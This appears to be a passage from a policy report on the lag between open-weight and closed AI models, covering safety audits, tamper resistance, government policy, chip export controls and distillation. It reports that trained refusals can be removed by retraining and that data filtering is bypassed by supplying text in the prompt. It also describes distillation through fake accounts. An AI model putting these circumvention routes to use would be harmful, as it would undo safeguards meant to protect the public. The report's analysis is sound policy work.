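According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the model's licence requires hosting companies with group revenue above $10 billion in a year to pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. This may make the largest hosts more careful, but it doesn't bind criminals who run the model on their own machines.

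AISI says developers of open-weight models already have workable methods for auditing, as well as for training, safeguarding and access. It says no current approach guarantees safety but that combining several could reduce the risk. An audit is most useful if the auditor can retrain the model as an attacker would and compare it with the best open model. It is also more useful if the auditor reports while the developer can still cancel the release, since an audit after publication can only help defenders prepare.

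### Which protections survive modification

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the paper that AISI researchers co-wrote, treats resistance to tampering as one of the field's unsolved problems. The results so far differ a great deal between measures:

| Measure | Does it survive in the hands of someone with the weights? |
|---|---|
| Trained refusals | No, as the gpt-oss test showed |
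| Fine-tuning designed to resist tampering | Not for long, as AISI found |
| Halving some of the biology data | Little effect to begin with. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose data OpenAI had not thinned in this way |
| Removing dangerous biology data | Longest so far, but not against every method |

Removing dangerous biology from the training data has the best evidence behind it. In the filtering study by AISI, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of dangerous text. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool, so an attacker with the right documents might get help that the model couldn't give from memory. The gpt-oss result suggests that developers have to remove far more than half of the relevant material to get much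 benefit.

Nobody has shown a comparable result for cyber. Filtering is likely to be harder there because attacking a network draws on general programming and the ability to carry out a long plan, while dangerous biology depends heavily on specific facts. When gpt-oss failed at cyber tasks, Wallace and colleagues mostly saw general failures, such as poor use of time or giving up too soon. Z.ai says that as it trained GLM-5.3 further, its cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". A developer could remove every hacking manual from the training data and still produce a model capable of cyberattacks by making it better at programming.

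Tencent still reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but imperfect. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score through further training alone, so a well-funded attacker might restore much of what Tencent and Moonshot removed.

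These reductions also make general measurements of the lag less useful for security. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on a general index, but it probably lags further on offensive cyber tasks, because Moonshot deliberately weakened its cyber abilities.

### Where governments stand

No current policy in Britain, the United States, the European Union or China makes the release of weights depend on how many months open models trail closed ones, and all four use other measures or none.

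Britain comes closest to citing the lag in decisions on releasing weights, because AISI has published an estimate of it. AISI calls the release of a dangerous open-weight model a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", but says the challenge is to balance this risk against the benefits. It has not proposed limits on publishing weights.

In a July 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, assessed open-weight models by their marginal risk. It found that the evidence at that time did not justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out later restrictions and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. President Biden had ordered the report, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

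A White House official described the Trump administration's policy on open weights as "strong support" in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. In August, the administration asked makers of closed American models with leading cyber abilities to submit them for voluntary testing but exempted American open-weight models, as Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The exemption makes little difference while open models trail the closed frontier, because they would rarely count as leading. If the lag disappeared, the exemption would cover leading models that, unlike closed ones, a company can't withdraw after release.

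The US government treats Chinese open-weight models differently. The administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican committee chairs in the House wanted to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models.

The EU measures models by the computing power used to train them. Its AI Act excuses developers of open models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. A model can exceed this threshold and still be well behind the frontier. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*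 (2026), which is twice the EU's threshold.

China has not settled its position. Xi Jinping's speech in July 2026 called for openness and, in the next of its four points, for "security and controllability" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Analysts quoted by Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, thought that a change of policy might be near as models such as GLM-5.2 closed the gap. In October the government proposed export licences for some model weights. One trigger would be a place in the world's top ten, which measures a model's position relative to its rivals by rank rather than in months. A few days later, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered to go on releasing models openly, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

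### Which arguments depend on the lag

People who argue about open weights often have money at stake. Jensen Huang, who urged the US government to avoid "premature restrictions", is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips used to run open models. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose executives are sceptical of open weights, sell access to closed models. Both sides' arguments still deserve an answer, and a change in the lag would affect only some of them.

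The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the harm restrictions on open models would do to "innovation and liberty" is a greater risk than the models' threat to security. The concern about liberty doesn't depend on the lag, but the claim about security partly does, because the closer open models come to closed ones with dangerous abilities, the harder it is to call the security risk minor.

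Z.ai's case for publishing GLM-5.3 was that an open world "must also have an open shield". A shorter lag strengthens this argument but also increases the danger, because defenders without access to closed models would get a more up-to-date tool, and so would attackers.

Arguing for restraint, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". That threshold depends on absolute ability, so the lag doesn't show where it is. Once closed models have crossed it, though, the lag can help estimate when open models will.

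Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims that a capable enough open model could help people make biological weapons from publicly available material. A shorter lag in biology would bring that danger sooner, but nobody has measured that lag. Filtering a model's training data may not prevent the danger, because the model can still use dangerous information that an attacker finds and supplies.

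The argument about competition with China depends on the gap between American and Chinese open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that leading American laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks. In return, the laboratories would be protected from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. The models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and the institute believes there is a range of capability that meets both conditions, "even if it is narrow".

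Raschka estimates that, on general ability, the best American open-weight model is 177 days behind the best closed models and the best Chinese one is 93 days behind. An American release that only partly closed the gap with the Chinese model would add little marginal risk, because people can already download a better model, but it would also give few of them a reason to switch. To win users from Kimi K3.1 Pro on quality, a laboratory would have to publish a model less than 93 days behind its best closed rivals. Any such release would give attackers a more capable model, unless the developer had first weakened it in the dangerous areas. If Chinese developers cut their lag further, the range in which a release could compete on quality would narrow.

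## Using the lag in decisions on export controls

Export controls target countries, so most of them depend on the gap between American and Chinese developers. AISI instead measured the gap between closed and open-weight models from any country. In 2026 the two gaps were about the same size, so they are easy to confuse.

### Open against closed, China against the United States

CAISI charts the most capable publicly released models of each country, and in May it put the United States roughly eight months ahead. AISI's four to seven months for cyber is close to that because the leading open-weight models were Chinese and the leading closed ones American, so the two institutes were largely comparing the same companies. The gaps would come apart if companies changed what they publish:

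| Event | Lag of open models behind closed ones | Lag of China behind the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company sells its best model only as a service | Grows | Stays the same |
| A Chinese company weakens a model's cyber skills before publishing it, but sells the full version as a service | Grows on cyber | Stays the same |
| An American company publishes the weights of the world's best model | Falls to zero | Stays the same until Chinese developers build on those weights |
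| A Chinese company matches the American frontier with a closed model | Stays the same | Falls to zero |

Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship model private in the autumn of 2026, so China's lag and the open-weight lag may already have begun to differ. China's proposed export licences for weights would widen the difference. If the best Chinese closed model trailed the American frontier by two months and the best open-weight model trailed it by five, a US official who took AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag as China's lag would overestimate the American lead by three months.

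### What the lag shows about chip controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. AISI lists access to computing power among the factors that will determine the gap, so the lag seems like a natural test of whether the restrictions work.

Supporters of the controls point to the American lead. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire credits the controls with helping to create a lead of about seven months. DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the frontier, and admitted that it couldn't offer V4-Pro to most customers because it lacked the chips. That shortage is better evidence of the controls' effect than the lag is, because it shows directly that DeepSeek needed more chips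 than it had. But DeepSeek needed those chips to serve customers, and a company can have too few for that and still have enough to train a model.

Sceptics can use the same lag to argue against the controls. GLM-5.2 came out more than three and a half years after the controls began, yet it trailed closed models by only about four months on narrow cyber tasks. If the aim is to keep dangerous abilities out of Chinese hands, a delay of a few months achieves little. DeepSeek has also adapted V4 to run on Huawei's chips, which makes it less dependent on American ones. Michael Horowitz, another CFR fellow, thinks the size of the lead is the wrong thing to focus on, because a second-best model that is cheap and open can still spread quickly around the world.

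The lag can't settle this argument, because nobody has observed what it would be without controls. American developers of open-weight models are one comparison, since the controls don't keep them from buying chips. On Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model trails the closed frontier by almost six months, about twice the lag of the best Chinese one. Unrestricted access to chips therefore doesn't guarantee a short lag. The comparison is rough, though, because the strongest American companies keep their best models closed.

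Chinese companies also found ways around the controls. They could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. Smugglers brought other chips into China. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes a US indictment alleging that people used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers, to hide that the real ones had gone to China.

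The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. If the study is right, the short lag reflects weak enforcement of export controls, and developers without those chips might have trailed by much more. Outsiders could run this check only because the weights were public.

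### From a shortage of computing power to a lag in months

McGuire argues that closing the loopholes would give the United States a lead "measured in years, not months". A simple model shows how large an advantage that would take. Suppose a model's ability depends only on effective computing power, meaning the computing used in training multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it. American developers have k times as much as Chinese ones, and effective computing grows by a factor of G each year in both countries. Then

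lag in months = 12 × ln k / ln G

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) described a several-fold increase each year in the scale of leading developers' largest models. The middle column below assumes only that computing grows fourfold each year. The right-hand column also assumes that both countries share a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, which fits McGuire's view that Chinese laboratories are largely keeping up on efficiency.

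| American advantage in computing | Lag if effective computing grows 4-fold a year | Lag if it grows 12-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 3 months |
| 5 times | 14 months | 8 months |
| 16 times | 24 months | 13 months |

The fivefold row has some factual support. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 that BIS used as the threshold for the most advanced closed models in 2025. The leading American runs of 2026 were probably larger still. With shared efficiency gains, a fivefold advantage in computing power gives a lag of eight months, which is close to CAISI's estimate. However, the growth rates are assumptions, and the match may be a coincidence.

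The model is more useful for showing how weakly a lag in months reflects the controls. If growth speeds up from fourfold to 12-fold a year, the lag falls by almost half even though the American advantage in chips stays the same. A two-year lead would require a 16-fold advantage at the slower rate and a 144-fold advantage at the faster one. The formula also leaves out learning from American models, which can help Chinese developers do better than it predicts.

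### Chip policy at the end of 2026

In November 2026 the United States moved against the renting of chips. BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out its main terms:

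- Suppliers need a licence to send the chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).
- A data centre that already has the chips needs permission before it starts providing such access.
- Suppliers need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for buyers with American headquarters.

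The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. With 16-bit numbers, the limit comes to 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. A training run of 2 × 10^25 operations would take about ten months at that speed, and longer in practice, because chips train models at less than their peak speed. A Chinese company could still rent useful amounts of computing below the limit, but it would struggle to train a leading model that way.

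The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and had supported a bill that would have extended its powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that affected companies expect it to matter.

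The US government still allows Nvidia to sell H200 and H20 chips to vetted Chinese companies. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then said in November that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

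These changes will affect the lag slowly, if at all. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, and developers will have trained most models released early that year on chips they could use before the rule. If the gap between Chinese and American developers widens, the cause could be the rule, the end of Nvidia's sales or faster American progress. McGuire expects American companies to speed up by using AI to develop their next models. A small change in the lag could also come from the method, since matching an open model to a neighbouring closed release instead can move its lag by more than two months.

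### The 2025 rule on exporting weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control finished models as well as chips. BIS's framework required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with exceptions for low-risk destinations. BIS reasoned that anyone who steals weights can copy them and immediately send them anywhere. The framework put no new restrictions on using a model through the developer's service.

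The rule identified the most advanced models by the amount of computing used to train them. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS considered this a reasonable proxy for performance and set the limit at 10^26 operations. The commentary *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* says BIS estimated that fewer than five models in the world exceeded that limit.

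BIS required no licence for open weights. US export rules don't cover published technology, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out, and this exemption extended to most models a company built from open ones. Such a model came under control only if the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. Once the best open model had used more than 10^26 operations, the same number that defined the most advanced closed models, the quarter would have been the higher amount, and the limit would have risen with the training compute of the best open model.

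AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a database entry with an unreviewed machine-written summary, describes the limit for closed models as adjustable too. If that is right, BIS could have raised it as open models improved. But a regulator can't tell from a computing limit alone when an open model has caught up. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations stays above a fixed limit of 10^26 even if a more efficient open model matches it with a tenth of the computing.

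Refusing to export a model's weights keeps an ability from a foreign buyer only until the buyer can get it elsewhere. Once an open model has that ability, the control costs the American company a sale without keeping the ability from the buyer. Based on AISI's July figures, a control on a new closed model's cyber abilities would be useful for roughly four to seven months. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues more broadly that the US government can't effectively restrict the spread of advanced AI once weights are public.

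That claim is true of abilities that open models already have, but exporting a model's weights hands over all of its abilities at once. Safeguards are different, because a developer can relax them on one skill and keep them on another. A control on the weights of Opus 4.6 would still have had a purpose in June 2026, because GLM-5.2 had matched it only on narrow tasks. An official deciding when to lift such a control should use the longest lag among the dangerous abilities, including the lag in biology, which has not yet been measured.

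BIS also argued that holding back the newest weights would give governments and companies time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before the weights spread. A short lag weakens this reason for the control but doesn't remove it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time in the same sense, and as with safeguards, the value of that time depends on whether anyone uses it to prepare.

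Companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that it would not enforce it, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. The new rule's main provisions concern chips and rented computing power, not weights. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* argues that only informal White House pressure, not a statute, keeps Mythos Preview restricted, and that this pressure works only while the model has a meaningful lead over the best open-weight alternative.

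### How distillation affects the lag

A company can learn from a closed model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Worked solutions and records of the model using tools are especially useful because they contain the steps as well as the result. The developer doesn't have to find out by expensive trial and error which steps succeed, since the other company has already done that.

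Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. CFR cites allegations of more than 24,000 fake accounts and over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for an account to look like a busy customer's. According to The Decoder, US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

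These accusations come from companies and officials with an interest in the matter. The number of exchanges shows that somebody collected data, but not how much the data helped. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the distilled answers and compare the lags, and nobody has published such a comparison.

Distillation probably shortens the lag, because a developer with few chips benefits from the computing an American company used to train its model. If so, distillation hides part of the effect of chip controls. But it can't close the gap alone, because a developer can copy only a model it can already use, and collecting that model's answers and training on them takes time.

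The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks and badly on exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so Claude's answers contain few examples of that work to copy. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with these safeguards off, which means they measured skills that outsiders can rarely see. If the explanation is right, safeguards on closed models also protect the American lead, and relaxing them would give rivals training material.

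The evidence for this explanation is weak, because Kimi K3's results look like an ordinary lag. Most closed models from a few months earlier also fell short of the top of ExploitBench. V4-Pro also did far worse than GPT-5.5 on PortBench, which tests ordinary programming that there is little reason for classifiers to block, so Chinese models can be weak even where closed models answer freely. After further training, GLM-5.3 later came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so a developer can apparently take only months to add whatever distillation leaves out.

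When V4 came out in April 2026, the Trump administration had responded to distillation with more warnings than penalties. The day before the release, the White House had formally accused Chinese groups of industrial-scale distillation and said it would explore ways to hold them to account. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. Jessica Brandt of CFR proposed financial sanctions and adding the companies to the Entity List, which restricts trade with the foreign organisations on it. She also wanted the government to share threat intelligence with American developers and make it easier for them to cooperate.

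Testers could check whether such measures work by measuring the lag separately on tasks that closed models answer freely and tasks that their classifiers block. Less distillation should lengthen the lag on ordinary programming but barely change it on browser exploits, while a tighter chip supply should lengthen both lags.
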